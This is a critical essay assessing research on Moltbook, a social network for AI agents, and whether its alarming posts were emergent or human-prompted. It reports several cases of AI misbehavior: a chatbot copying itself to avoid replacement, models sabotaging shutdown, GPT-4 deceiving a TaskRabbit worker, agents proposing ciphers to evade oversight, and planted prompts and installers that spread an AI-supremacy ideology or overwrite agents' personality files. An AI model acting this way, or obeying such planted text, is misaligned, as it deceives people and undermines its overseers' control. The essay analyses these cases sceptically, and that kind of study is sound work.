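*Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) looked for the four-hour rhythm across the whole site, using 220,461 comments from 63.5 hours. The result was 0.03 on a scale from 0, where comments are spread evenly through the four-hour cycle, to 1, where they all come at the same point in it. This is only weak evidence against Li, because thousands of agents could each keep a steady rhythm and still produce an even stream of comments if they started at different times.

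### Regular accounts with a person behind them

The other half of the method has the same weakness. Regular posting is good evidence that software is sending the posts, but a simple script can be as regular as any agent. Li acknowledged that a sophisticated operator could schedule prompts at even intervals, but thought this would limit the operator's flexibility. Someone who wants the same advertisement to appear every two hours has little need for that flexibility.

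One of Li's results suggests that such accounts may have been common. The median account in the autonomous group posted 11.3 times a day, compared with 5.0 in the human-influenced group. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time can post only six times a day. The shorter interval that Moltbook introduced on 5 February may explain some of the difference, and some agents probably ran on their own schedules. But simple scripts would also post frequently and evenly, and the CoV can't be used to distinguish them from agents.

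Li had no posts of known origin on which to test the classification, and acknowledges this in both versions of the paper. With a few hundred agents whose operators had kept records of every prompt, Li could have counted how often the method was right. Without such a test, the error rates for the 15.3% and 54.8% figures are unknown.

### Tracing six themes

Li next asked who had started the themes that made Moltbook famous. For each of six themes, Li searched for a list of keywords, found the earliest post or comment containing one, and looked up the CoV of the account that wrote it. Li also compared how common each theme was before the outage and after the restart, assuming that material which needed human effort would decline.

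| Theme | First keyword match (UTC) | Timing of that account | Decline after the restart | Li's verdict on 12 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular | 2.53-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | Irregular | 2.88-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Mixed (CoV 0.881) | 7.22-fold | Human-seeded |
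| "My human" | Not given | Unclassified | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Not given | Unclassified | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

The first consciousness post was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered this "unlikely to emerge from an untrained system" and more like careful human writing. But the models behind the agents had been trained, and they can easily write an essay linking three technical fields.

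It was probably a post by an agent named Dominus, since Lewis cites one titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". That same night Dominus published two comments 0.43 seconds apart, the second 601 characters long, so software was clearly sending its comments. Its operator could still have suggested the subject. But attracting attention would have been an odd motive, because by Lewis's count the site's seventh post came more than an hour later.

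Human initiative is easiest to believe in the cryptocurrency theme, because people stood to make money from it. In the first version, Li wrote that the timing "correctly identifies this as human-driven activity". But there was no independent evidence about who had written that first post, so Li could not know whether the identification was correct.

The search does seem to have found the founding announcement of Crustafarianism. The post declared the Church of Molt open with 63 prophet seats remaining, which fits a church with 64 prophets. Li thought the absurd humor and specific numbers bore "the hallmarks of human creative composition", but language models easily produce both.

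The time of the post, 20:40 UTC, is more useful. The operator, rk, said the agent had founded the religion while rk slept, but it was mid-afternoon in New York and before 10 p.m. in Berlin, though the middle of the night in much of Asia. The story is hard to believe if rk lives in the Americas and keeps ordinary hours, but Li does not report where rk lives.

The account with the first anti-human match had a CoV of 0.881. An unprompted agent that posted at a random 22% of its wake-ups would have about the same CoV. The keywords for this theme included "obsolete" and "humans are", so a post that said "humans are asleep" would have matched. Even with such a loose search, the theme appeared in only 0.43% of posts before the outage. Li does not establish that the first match was hostile to people or that it was connected to the "total purge" manifesto.

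Posts about "my human" were far more common, at 17.2% before the outage and 4.4% after the restart. Li attributed this theme to the platform because SKILL.md used the phrase. That reasonably explains where the phrase came from, but Li interpreted the declines in the two themes inconsistently. Li took the decline in anti-human posts as evidence that they had depended on people, but suggested, without giving evidence, that "my human" posts declined because the outage had temporarily disrupted the platform's suggestions.

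Li reached no firm conclusion about secret languages, the theme closest to the screenshots that had caused the most alarm. The account behind the first matching post had too few posts to classify. It is unclear whether keywords such as "AI-to-AI" picked up the thread that Karpathy shared, which Li did not examine separately.

Lewis's timing data are more informative about eudaemon_0, the account that posted the famous thread. She counted 6,224 comments from the account in eleven calendar days, including two, of 704 and 763 characters, that arrived less than a millisecond apart. This is strong evidence that software sent the comments, but it does not show who chose the thread's subject.

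For all six themes, the first use of a keyword may also have had little to do with the post that later went viral. If a person had typed the first post about consciousness on 28 January, agents could still have written the next thousand without reading it, because models already had a strong tendency to discuss the subject. Finding an early example through the search doesn't show that it influenced later posts.

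Li emphasized that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous account and called this "independent validation" of the method. But only four of the accounts that first posted these themes had a usable score, and Li's measure classified only 15.3% of all accounts as autonomous. Even if timing had nothing to do with viral themes, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

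### The outage as an experiment

Li relied most on the outage that followed the discovery of the security flaws. By Li's account, Moltbook reset every agent's key, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. This created a natural experiment, in which an outside event affects two groups differently and so helps to tell them apart. Li reported that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that the human-operated accounts had come back first and that the CoV had therefore identified them correctly.

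The outage itself could have produced much of this difference. Any account that posted before the shutdown and again just after the restart has a very long gap between posts, which raises its CoV. The overall figure also includes accounts that posted only before the outage or only well after it, which have no such gap. Unless Li removed the outage from the calculation, the early returners would tend to look irregular regardless of who ran them.

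Even if the difference is real, it may not show which agents humans were directing. If every agent needed a new key, a person had to reconnect each one, including those that then chose all their own posts. The agents with the most attentive operators would return first. Dana might reconnect Pincer within minutes of the restart and then not give it another instruction for a month.

Li also gives conflicting accounts of which agents returned first. In one passage of the revised version, Li says that regular agents came back later because their operators had to notice the outage and log them in again. In another, Li reports that the share of autonomous accounts rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the three days after it. Li's explanation for the rise is that heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people did.

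The percentages could both be right, because one covers six hours and the other three days. But the explanations contradict each other about whether regular agents needed a person to reconnect them. If an early return by either group counts as support for the method, the outage is a weak test of it.

#### When was the site down?

Li dates the outage from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 UTC on 3 February and describes it as about 44 hours long, but those times are 67 hours and 50 minutes apart. One of the dates is probably wrong, since moving either by one day would give 43 hours and 50 minutes. Li's introduction says in one place that the site went offline on 1 February. But the methods section uses the 31 January time to separate posts from before and after the breach, so the mistake may have affected the results as well as the description.

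Other records are hard to reconcile with a complete shutdown on any of these dates. Lewis quotes one post from 1 February and another from 2 February. *MoltNet* (2026) lists four datasets with material from both days. Luo and colleagues collected their data from the site on 2 February, and Li's own paper reports 101 comments from four very active accounts on that date.

Eziz found a 41.7-hour gap in an archive of Moltbook comments, from the morning of 31 January to early on 2 February. The same archive contains 38,166 posts from that period, so posting continued. Eziz thought the archive had probably failed to collect comments, though he could not rule out a real interruption. After the gap, comments continued without another long break until late on 4 February, including during the time when Li says the site restarted.

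Moltbook may well have had a serious disruption that weekend, and some agents probably lost access. But a natural experiment of this kind needs a clear beginning and end, and the available records conflict on both. It is also uncertain when Moltbook reset the keys.

#### Why did the themes decline?

The decline in anti-human posts has a similar problem. In the first version, with data through 5 February, Li found that their share had fallen 3.05-fold; with five more days of data, it had fallen 7.22-fold. If the share fell because operators had not yet reconnected their agents, it should have started to recover as more of them did. A continuing decline fits better with a novelty wearing off or a growing volume of other posts.

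Of 629 accounts that Li had classed as autonomous in the initial period, 474 posted nothing in the extension. A theme that those agents had started by themselves would therefore also have become rarer, so a theme's decline can't show that people started it.

### What changed between 7 and 12 February

One of the main arguments for the method had disappeared, but the revised paper says that the additional data "refine but do not alter the core findings".

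| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Data through | 5 February | 10 February |
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Minimum posts per account | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous (CoV below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Human-influenced (CoV above 1.0) | 36.8% | 54.8% |
| Timing and content | Associated | No significant association |
| Timing and type of owner | Associated | No significant association |
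| Threads with more comments | Autonomous | Human-influenced |

In the first version, Li argued that several independent signs supported using timing to separate human from autonomous posts. Irregular accounts were more likely to have an owner with no followers on X (28.5%, against 18.3% for the most regular accounts). Their posts also scored about twice as high on a scale of supposed human influence, which gave points for features such as advertising and signs of a completed task. Li wrote that if the timing varied only at random, it should have no systematic relationship with content or owners.

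In the revised version, Li found no such relationship. Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.04 both for timing and content and for timing and owners, and neither result was statistically significant. By the first version's reasoning, we would expect these results if the timing were noise. Li instead concluded that the three signs measured separate aspects of human involvement and that their independence was "itself informative".

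That is possible, since a person can order an agent to write thoughtful philosophy and an agent can advertise something unprompted. The revised content measure was also cruder, because Li had no language model scores for the additional posts and had to rely on matching phrases. The methods section still says that a model had scored all 226,938 posts. The content and owner data no longer support the timing measure, which leaves the outage as its main evidence, but this doesn't prove that the measure is worthless.

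Some figures in the revised version appear to come from the earlier analysis. The comparison figure of 36.9% in the outage experiment is close to the first version's share of human-influenced accounts, but the revised share is 54.8%. The test statistic did not change either. Li also reports the same 158 clusters of similar posts in both versions, although the second covered more than twice as many posts. Li presents these clusters as support for the timing measure, but they can't serve as new confirmation of it.

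The results on comments reversed within five days. On 7 February, threads started by autonomous accounts drew more comments on average (24.8 against 21.8), and Li suggested that agents might prefer the work of other agents. On 12 February, threads started by human-influenced accounts drew more (24.31 against 14.68), and Li suggested that people were writing for engagement. Either explanation would be plausible if the categories were reliable, but the reversal is a reason to doubt that they were.

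Li also changed the rule for deciding who had started a theme. The first version labeled a theme "likely human-seeded" only if its first author posted irregularly, so anti-human posts counted as mixed. The revised version also applied the label to themes that declined more than twofold after the restart. Anti-human posts had already shown a 3.05-fold decline in the first version, so their new label came from the new rule rather than the additional data. The relabeling raised the count of themes with strong signs of human origin from three to four.

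In a note in both versions, Li said that the work was done under extreme time pressure, with extensive use of AI tools to collect and analyze the data, and that errors might remain. The first version refers to the platform's closure, though Moltbook was still running.

### "Fundamentally ambiguous"

According to Li, the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies manipulation on social media, had examined about 47,000 posts from the site's first three days and judged the line between human and AI authorship to be "fundamentally ambiguous". It found that people could influence posts in several ways that the site's design could not prevent. Li objected that the institute had treated the difficulty of telling human and AI posts apart as a conclusion rather than a problem to solve.

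Li's objection was reasonable, but the attempt supported the institute's position because timing was a poor substitute for operators' own records. Those records could settle the origin of a particular post, so "fundamentally" is a little too strong if it means that nobody could ever find out.

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* treats the ambiguity as a reason for caution about claims of emergent behavior. It is equally a reason for caution about Li's statement that "a human prompted an agent to post about consciousness", which Li made without having seen any such prompt.

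The part of the study that holds up best concerns four accounts and does not depend on the CoV or the outage. EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone produced 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those Li had collected through 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Almost all of the comments with a readable date were posted on 5 February.

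This is very good evidence of coordinated automation. Li also concluded that one person ran all four accounts. That is less certain, because the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts. Even so, the number of comments, like the number of registered agents, is a poor guide to how many independent agents took part.

Li also established that many accounts posted at irregular intervals. In the search for the origins of six themes, none could be shown to have begun with an agent acting on its own. That leaves the claims of emergent behavior unproved, but it doesn't show that people were behind the posts.

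## March to November 2026: what later studies did with posts of unknown origin

Moltbook itself tried to keep people from posting by adding a puzzle in February. It was a reverse CAPTCHA, designed to be easy for programs and hard for people. Anyone submitting a post got a math problem about lobsters, written in deliberately garbled text, with a short time limit. Language models can read such text much faster than people can.

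The puzzle tests whether the sender has access to a language model, so solving it is poor evidence of who wrote the post. Suppose Dana writes a manifesto and wants to post it under Pincer's name. Her script submits the text, gives the puzzle to ChatGPT and sends back the answer within seconds. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs of security risks on the site, reports that people could also get past the test by hand. The posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected up to 9 March have a verification status, such as "verified", "failed" or "bypassed". That status probably records the result of the puzzle, in which case Dana's manifesto would count as verified.

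Meta bought the site on 10 March for an undisclosed price. A spokesperson said that Moltbook's team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, and that the deal would open up new ways for agents to work for people and businesses. Meta bought the site although Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, had said earlier that he did not find Moltbook particularly interesting and was amused that humans were sneaking in and posing as bots.

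On 6 June the site claimed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 were "human-verified", meaning only that a person had vouched for the account. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 accounts that had posted or commented by 6 October. The paper put this at about 12% of registrations, but it divided by the 1.5 million that Moltbook had reported in its first week. The share is 6.4% of the June total.

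Most of those accounts appeared early. Weekly active accounts peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than a factor of ten. By October, only a few tens of accounts a day were posting for the first time, although the site still received roughly 10,000 posts daily. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* had found 175,036 accounts by 29 March, so studies that stop in March cover most of the accounts that ever wrote anything.

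### What researchers called the accounts

Academic papers on Moltbook began to appear in February, and they disagreed about who used it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) said there were "no human users in the interaction loop". Zerhoudi and colleagues began their paper by calling Moltbook a network where every participant is an AI agent. But *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* noted that human participation "is not restricted", which was correct, since a Wired reporter had posted from a terminal in the site's first week.

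The mistake hardly matters for some results. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied how activity changed when Moltbook rewrote its instruction files. People who post by hand don't follow HEARTBEAT.md, so their presence would tend to obscure such an effect rather than create one.

The mistake is more serious when a paper explains why the accounts post. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) calls their participation "discretionary social activity" and compares it to software developers visiting Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, alongside their jobs. This assumes the autonomy that was in dispute. Developers decide to visit Stack Overflow, whereas Pincer visits Moltbook because Dana sent it a link and the skill put the visit on its checklist.

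De Marzo and colleagues also treat the accounts as agents, but they caution near the end that nobody can fully verify how autonomously the accounts operate. They still think the number of interactions makes it unlikely that people directly controlled individual ones.

Scripts could have produced much of that volume. In De Marzo and colleagues' own data, spam bots had flooded only 33,578 posts, 0.8% of the total, with roughly 10 million comments, about half of all the comments stored. They removed those posts before their analysis, but scripts that repeated themselves less could have passed the filter. They also write that every agent in their data ran on OpenClaw, which cannot be right, because ChatBotKit's agents posted from that company's own software.

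They also found that only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes were downvotes. Accounts that disliked a post almost never voted against it, so the score of an alarming post like the "total purge" manifesto counted its supporters (and any fake ones) but left out nearly all its opponents. The replies, most of which dismissed the manifesto, were a better guide to opinion.

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) were more careful in *Let There Be Claws*. They use "agent" for any account that can post, comment or vote, and avoid claims about "provenance, belief, or intent". They mention Crustafarianism as an example of a viral theme and say that public traces alone cannot establish how much of it came from prompting. This position fits the evidence best, but it limits what they can conclude. They report that the median account was visibly active for 2.48 minutes, but can't tell whether that was typically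 an agent that ran once and never returned or a person trying out a script.

10a Labs set aside the question of whether a person or an agent wrote each post, arguing that the attacks it documents are dangerous either way. That is right for those attacks, because a post that persuades agents to hand over their passwords does the same damage if a person typed it. 10a Labs classified 3,378 of 228,684 posts as explicitly malicious, and that count would be the same if people had written all of them.

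But the same study reports that posts about philosophy and identity drew unusually high engagement, and suggests that agents may "organically gravitate" toward such content. That interpretation depends on who was posting and commenting. SKILL.md had recommended some of those subjects, and operators could also ask for them. One of the study's clusters consists of 41 heavily discussed posts about working while humans sleep, which is Pincer's subject. The cluster doesn't show whether agents came up with the idea themselves, read it in the feed or got it from their operators.

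Several papers cite Li's timing study, with varying caution. 10a Labs writes that a majority of active accounts "may involve human influence". A later study of ideas that spread between agents cites Li in concluding that much of the supposedly emergent behavior appears to come from humans with bots. Because Li never checked the method against posts of known origin, the citation adds little to that study's evidence.

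Public data can at least show what some accounts were for. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* ranked accounts by betweenness, a measure of how often an account lies on the shortest path connecting two others. Eudaemon_0, whose thread on private messaging Karpathy had shared, came second. According to its profile, it helped agents "connect securely with each other through ClaudeConnect", its operator's app. The accounts in first and third place both promoted a culture publication called FinallyOffline. None of this identifies who wrote the thread, but readers who checked the profile would have known that the account recommending encrypted messaging had been set up to do so.

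### Did ideas spread from agent to agent?

The most alarming reading of Moltbook was that agents were infecting one another with ideas, and one of Karpathy's stated worries was text that spreads like a virus. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in the laboratory and then looked for it in Moltbook's posts. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellows program. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes an agent pass it on to others.

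In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a prompt designed to spread an ideology. They had developed the prompt by having a language model rewrite candidates over several generations and keeping those that spread best. When the ideology was AI supremacy and the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, agents with ordinary instructions dropped their coding tasks, wrote "Liberation is inevitable" in their memory files, and discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 did not adopt the ideology. Truly harmful actions were rare even with Gemini.

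Nobody had told the other five agents to be hostile. Someone who saw only their messages could easily have mistaken the plotting for a spontaneous revolt, but the researchers knew it began with the prompt they had planted. On Moltbook, the first prompt is on somebody's private computer, where researchers can't see it. A thread in which a dozen agents call for liberation could also have started with a planted prompt, even if every reply in it was autonomous.

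To search Moltbook itself, Papadopoulos and colleagues started with about 1.4 million posts collected up to 18 March. They dropped the half that mentioned mbc-20, a heavily spammed crypto token. They then searched for phrases that might help an idea of this kind spread, such as "repost this" or "modify your soul", and found about 35,000 candidates. They used a language model to judge which of those were real attempts to propagate something, leaving roughly 2,000 posts by about 400 accounts. Finally, they looked for other posts that shared links, unusual names, ten-word sequences or general meaning with these.

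In nearly all of the resulting clusters, which at first looked like outbreaks, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts. These clusters died out soon after those accounts stopped posting.

The clearest example was an invitation from an account called MizukiAI to post in a submolt named m/askmoltys. It told agents to save the rule in their memory and to paste the full invitation at the end of every future post. Seven accounts, posting at the same steady rate, produced the great majority of the posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues think one person probably ran all seven. Some other accounts obeyed the invitation, so it could influence an agent that read it. But there was no sign that those agents recruited others in turn, as viral spread would require.

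Crustafarianism was a partial exception. One account drove most of its posts too, but more of the activity around it looked independent, and some continued after the main account slowed down. The church also had an installer, which overwrote an agent's SOUL.md and memory with the church's own text when the agent ran it.

This matters for judging the converts. If Pincer had run the installer on Monday, it might have preached about the sacred shell at every heartbeat from Tuesday on, without a word from Dana, because its personality file now contained the instruction to do so. Other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts that passed on the installation command, so the installer probably explains only a little of the religion's reach. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that the faith was also famous among people, and some agents may have joined because their operators had read about it.

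The agents did not need to pick up their preoccupation with memory from one another either. When the researchers asked language models to write self-spreading messages, 96% of the results contained themes of consciousness or persistence. When the request no longer mentioned SOUL.md or the wiping of agents' memories, 53% did. Both figures are inflated because an idea designed to survive will be partly about persistence anyway. The difference still suggests that OpenClaw's vocabulary, which nearly every agent on the site was given, pushes models toward writing Crustafarian-style scripture.

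The researchers searched only for explicit instructions to spread something, so they would have missed an idea that agents picked up because they found it appealing, such as an interest in private languages. They also left out comments, which far outnumbered posts. They inferred which accounts were "organic" partly from irregular timing, which is no more reliable here than in Li's study. They call their analysis "rough", but it is good evidence against a large, self-sustaining outbreak of the kind they searched for. It is much weaker evidence about quieter influence.

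An experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues makes the negative result more believable. They built a local copy of Moltbook, called Clawstagram, and tried to breed ideas that would spread through its posts. The methods that had worked when two agents exchanged direct messages failed on Clawstagram. Agents were more suspicious of social media than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the message. The researchers had moderate success only after adding a conventional computer virus that overwrote the reading agent's SOUL.md.

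### Proposing a language and using one

Some of the most widely shared screenshots had shown agents proposing a language of their own. At least one of the posts in those screenshots may never have existed, but other Moltbook posts did propose new languages. *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Beltoft, Brach and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500 of them. Some proposals were meant to save tokens, the small units of text that models process and companies charge for, and others were meant to evade human oversight.

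So the people who dismissed the whole subject as fake screenshots and app marketing were wrong. But the proposals were a tiny part of the site. Even ten times as many would be only about 0.1% of the 4.19 million posts that De Marzo and colleagues collected. A count of proposals also doesn't show how many agents thought of the idea independently. The famous screenshots had spread widely by 31 January, so any agent that posted later could have been imitating them or following a request from an operator who had seen them.

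A prominent example in the study is Symbiotica, a cipher made of graphic signs with bit strings hidden inside them. It came from Wib&Wob, an AI account with two personas. Someone may well have designed those personas, and perhaps their interest in ciphers too. Symbiotica was also an odd way to escape oversight, because its inventor introduced it on a forum that anyone could read.

Agents can publish a cipher without communicating in it. Pincer could post a table of 40 symbols and get 60 enthusiastic replies in English without any two agents exchanging a message in the new language. Language models are trained on a lot of text about invented languages and can produce a plausible specification in seconds.

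*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) blurs this distinction. Its example of what it calls "language encryption" begins with a manifesto in which an agent named SendItHighor complained that English was wordy, ambiguous and expensive in tokens. Two other agents, Strykes and Rumi_FoxMiko, took up the idea. The paper describes their replies as a "protocol handshake" and presents the episode as agents spontaneously shedding the redundancy of human language. But the manifesto and replies are evidence only that the agents were interested in a new language, not that they went on to use one. Calling the episode spontaneous also requires evidence about what SendItHighor's operator had asked for.

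Agents can develop working codes under the right conditions. *GlossoGen* (2026) ran controlled interactions in which agents negotiated codes noticeably different from English. It tested whether an agent could decode forms and meanings that had not come up before, which would be impossible if it had only memorized a list. Every model tested managed this at least some of the time. The study also replaced one agent with a newcomer and measured how well communication continued.

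The researchers could run those tests, which measure use, because they controlled the setting and had the full history of every run. The tests make it more plausible that agents on Moltbook could have built a private language if they had kept trying, but they are not evidence that any did.

### The strike of 1 March

Agents had also supposedly called a strike for 1 March. *The Moltbook Phenomenon*, a newsletter article by lambpetros on Meta's purchase, mentions that the site's agents had "staged a labor strike", in the same sentence as their religions and a darknet market. This passing remark is very weak evidence, and it remains unclear who called the strike, what the agents were meant to refuse to do, and whether any took part.

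Daily posts on Moltbook fell by almost half around that date, which could look like a strike. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop to Moltbook's revised checklist, which discouraged routine posting. Agents that followed the checklist would have posted less then even without a grievance.

Posting data wouldn't show whether personal assistants had gone on strike in any case. A strike would mean refusing their operators' work, such as sorting email or fixing code, which happens on private computers. An agent could refuse that work and keep posting about it on Moltbook, or announce its solidarity there and go on working.

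## What evidence a claim of emergent behavior needs

Someone who says that agents on Moltbook invented a private language is claiming that the post exists, that a model wrote it, that nobody asked for it, and that something about the agents or their contact with one another caused it. Each claim needs its own evidence. A screenshot is weak evidence that the post exists and no evidence for the other three claims. The table lists the questions roughly in the order an investigator would ask them.

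| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the post exist? | A live link, or a copy in an archive that somebody else runs | Who or what wrote it |
| Who controls the account, and what could they gain? | The operator's name, the agent's profile, any product or token connected with either | Whether the operator acted on the motive |
| What composed the words? | The model's log of that session | Whether somebody ordered the post |
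| What instructions came before it? | SOUL.md, SKILL.md, memory files and the operator's messages, as they stood at the time | Whether it was a one-off |
| Do agents of unrelated operators do the same? | A count across accounts with different owners | Whether they copied one another |
| Does it recur in a controlled run? | Repeated trials with known prompts, with and without the suspected cause | Whether that cause was at work on Moltbook |
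| Did it change anything beyond the text? | The agents' later actions, files or code | Where the idea came from |

An older story about GPT-4 shows why the instructions matter. The model tried to hire a worker through the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and pretended to be blind. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The prompts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone also hinted that it should lie.

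The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server after learning that researchers would replace it. He concluded that it did not want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine (2026) checked his account against transcripts from Apollo Research, which ran the test, and found that a human had given the chatbot the goal it was protecting. Quanta could correct the story because the chatbot's instructions were available.

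### Two Moltbook cases

The founding of Crustafarianism and Eudaemon_0's thread on private messaging are the best candidates for a trial, because both certainly existed and each has a known operator, at least by username.

| Question | Eudaemon_0's thread | Crustafarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Yes | Yes, with a website and scripture |
| Who controls the account, and what could they gain? | @calco_io, who had a messaging app to promote | rk, who gained attention at least |
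| What composed the words? | Unknown for this thread | Probably a model, but there are no public logs |
| What instructions came before it? | Unknown, though the agent's profile promotes the app | Unknown; rk says the agent acted overnight |
| Do unrelated operators' agents do the same? | At least one made a similar proposal | Yes, several founded religions |
| Does it recur in a controlled run? | Not established | In part: OpenClaw's vocabulary pushes models toward similar themes |
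| Did it change anything beyond the text? | Possibly, if other agents took up the app | Yes, an installer rewrote the personality files of agents that ran it |

Neither case can be traced further, because nobody has published the model's logs or the operator's instructions. The religion is still the much stronger case, because Alexander connects it with "Spiralism", a name for the mystical faiths that chatbots were already inventing before Moltbook. Those earlier faiths are decent evidence that models in this sort of setting readily produce religions, although the origin of this one is unproved. They would still be evidence for that general claim even if rk had ordered the whole thing.

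There is less supporting evidence that Eudaemon_0's thread was emergent behavior. One similar proposal from another agent is weak evidence of a pattern, and the operator's wish to promote an app already explains the thread's subject.

Agents with unrelated operators are also less independent than they seem. Many of them ran on Claude, started from the same stock files, and read the same feed. If 40 agents with different operators each started a religion in the same week, they may have chosen to do so separately, or a popular post may have triggered a habit of the model they shared. Such a habit would be worth knowing about, but it wouldn't be the creation of a community of agents.

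### One startling post among 43,000

By 31 January, Moltbook was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day, according to Li. Assume that one post in 10,000 is startling by chance, in the sense that a model happened to combine familiar themes in a way that alarms people. Nobody has measured that rate, and it serves here only to show the arithmetic:

43,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.3 startling posts a day

There would then be about four such posts a day to screenshot, even with nothing unusual going on among the agents. If the true rate were ten times lower, there would still be about three a week. Finding one is therefore very weak evidence of anything unusual, since people would have found one anyway.

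*Agents in the Wild* (2026) classified 646 posts, or 0.47% of its sample, as hostile to humans. At Moltbook's volume on 31 January, that rate would come to about 200 posts a day. Many of those would not have startled anyone, since the study describes such content as often satirical. It also found 21 times as many posts friendly to humans. Figures like these depend heavily on how researchers classify content. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of model answers repeatedly, changing only the judging model and the cutoffs. The share classified as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

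People also produce startling posts on purpose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people write or order 1% of posts to alarm readers, and that one attempt in 20 works. That makes 430 attempts and about 21 startling posts a day, compared with about four from the other 99% of posts. An investigator who traced all the startling posts would find that people wrote or ordered roughly five in six. The investigator might then conclude that humans wrote most of Moltbook, although in this example people wrote or ordered only 1% of posts.

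To estimate the real rate, researchers would need to define "startling" before reading any posts, then read a large random sample. If they found no startling posts in such a sample of 30,000, they could be about 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. Starting with the most popular posts would not work. The top post in *Agents in the Wild*, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, though the study covers only 27,269 agents. Another post with almost the same score came from SlimeZone, one of the four accounts that Li found commenting in close coordination.

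### What went wrong with ape language

In a paper written before Moltbook existed, Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming is an AI's covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users do not share.

A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people thought she had invented a new phrase. But she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Her trainers wrote down the feats that impressed them, but didn't work out how often such a pair of signs would occur by chance.

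Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. But he recorded every interaction, not just the good ones. When he played back the videos, he saw that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's signs also had little structure. One "sentence" of 16 signs repeatedly asked for an orange.

A viral Moltbook screenshot is a lot like the anecdote about Washoe, the chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. SKILL.md and the agents' personas played the role of the trainers' cues. Unconscious prompting matters most here. Dana could honestly deny telling Pincer what to post, even after weeks of rewriting its personality file, just as the trainers of another chimpanzee, Nim, would have honestly denied telling him what to sign. An operator's denial is evidence only of what the operator remembers and intended, so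 the files themselves are better evidence of what prompted the agent.

Summerfield and colleagues recommend reporting how often a behavior occurs, comparing it with a control condition, and specifying beforehand what would count as evidence. For Moltbook, researchers could set up 200 agents on a private copy of the site, give each a bland SOUL.md, and record everything. Half of the agents would read one another's posts. The other half would read only a fixed feed of ordinary forum posts and have no contact with other agents. If both halves proposed private languages equally often, contact between agents would not be the cause. Repeating the run without SKILL.md's suggested topics would show how much the platform contributed.

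The researchers could also vary the topic. If agents ask for an encrypted channel to swap gardening tips as readily as they ask for one to discuss their humans, they probably just tend to propose encrypted channels, whatever the topic. Summerfield and colleagues similarly argue that a model wavering between two conflicting instructions looks sinister when one of them is to shut down, but worries nobody when they are about which dessert to recommend.

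Controls like these have changed how researchers interpret one alarming result. Experimenters had reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, even when told to allow it. Gupta and colleagues recount that a follow-up investigation traced much of this behavior to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. The models had interfered with the shutdown, but self-preservation was no longer the obvious explanation.

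Gupta and colleagues distinguish between evidence of what a model does, what its behavior leads to, and why it happens. *Agents in the Wild* counts 99,952 mentions of governance and concludes that agents "spontaneously develop the same social institutions that human societies build". The count is evidence of what agents wrote about. "Spontaneously" is a claim about why they wrote it, and supporting that claim would require seeing their instructions. The count doesn't show that the agents developed institutions either, because they can discuss a constitution without obeying it. The study does leave open whether the agents' shared beliefs are anything more than patterns from their training data.

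#### Objections to the comparison

A single authentic example can prove that something is possible without any statistics, which is a good defense of many laboratory demonstrations. But hardly anyone doubted that a language model could write a rebellious post. The dispute over Moltbook was about whether agents wrote such posts without being asked, and a post of unknown origin can't prove that even one agent did.

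Another objection is that waiting for rigorous evidence could be disastrous if the danger is real. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people used calls for more evidence to delay the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels, but argue that weak evidence can justify precautions, such as monitoring and incident reports, as long as nobody presents that evidence as settled. This seems right. Karpathy's advice not to run OpenClaw was sensible because of the software's security problems, even if every post about private languages was a hoax.

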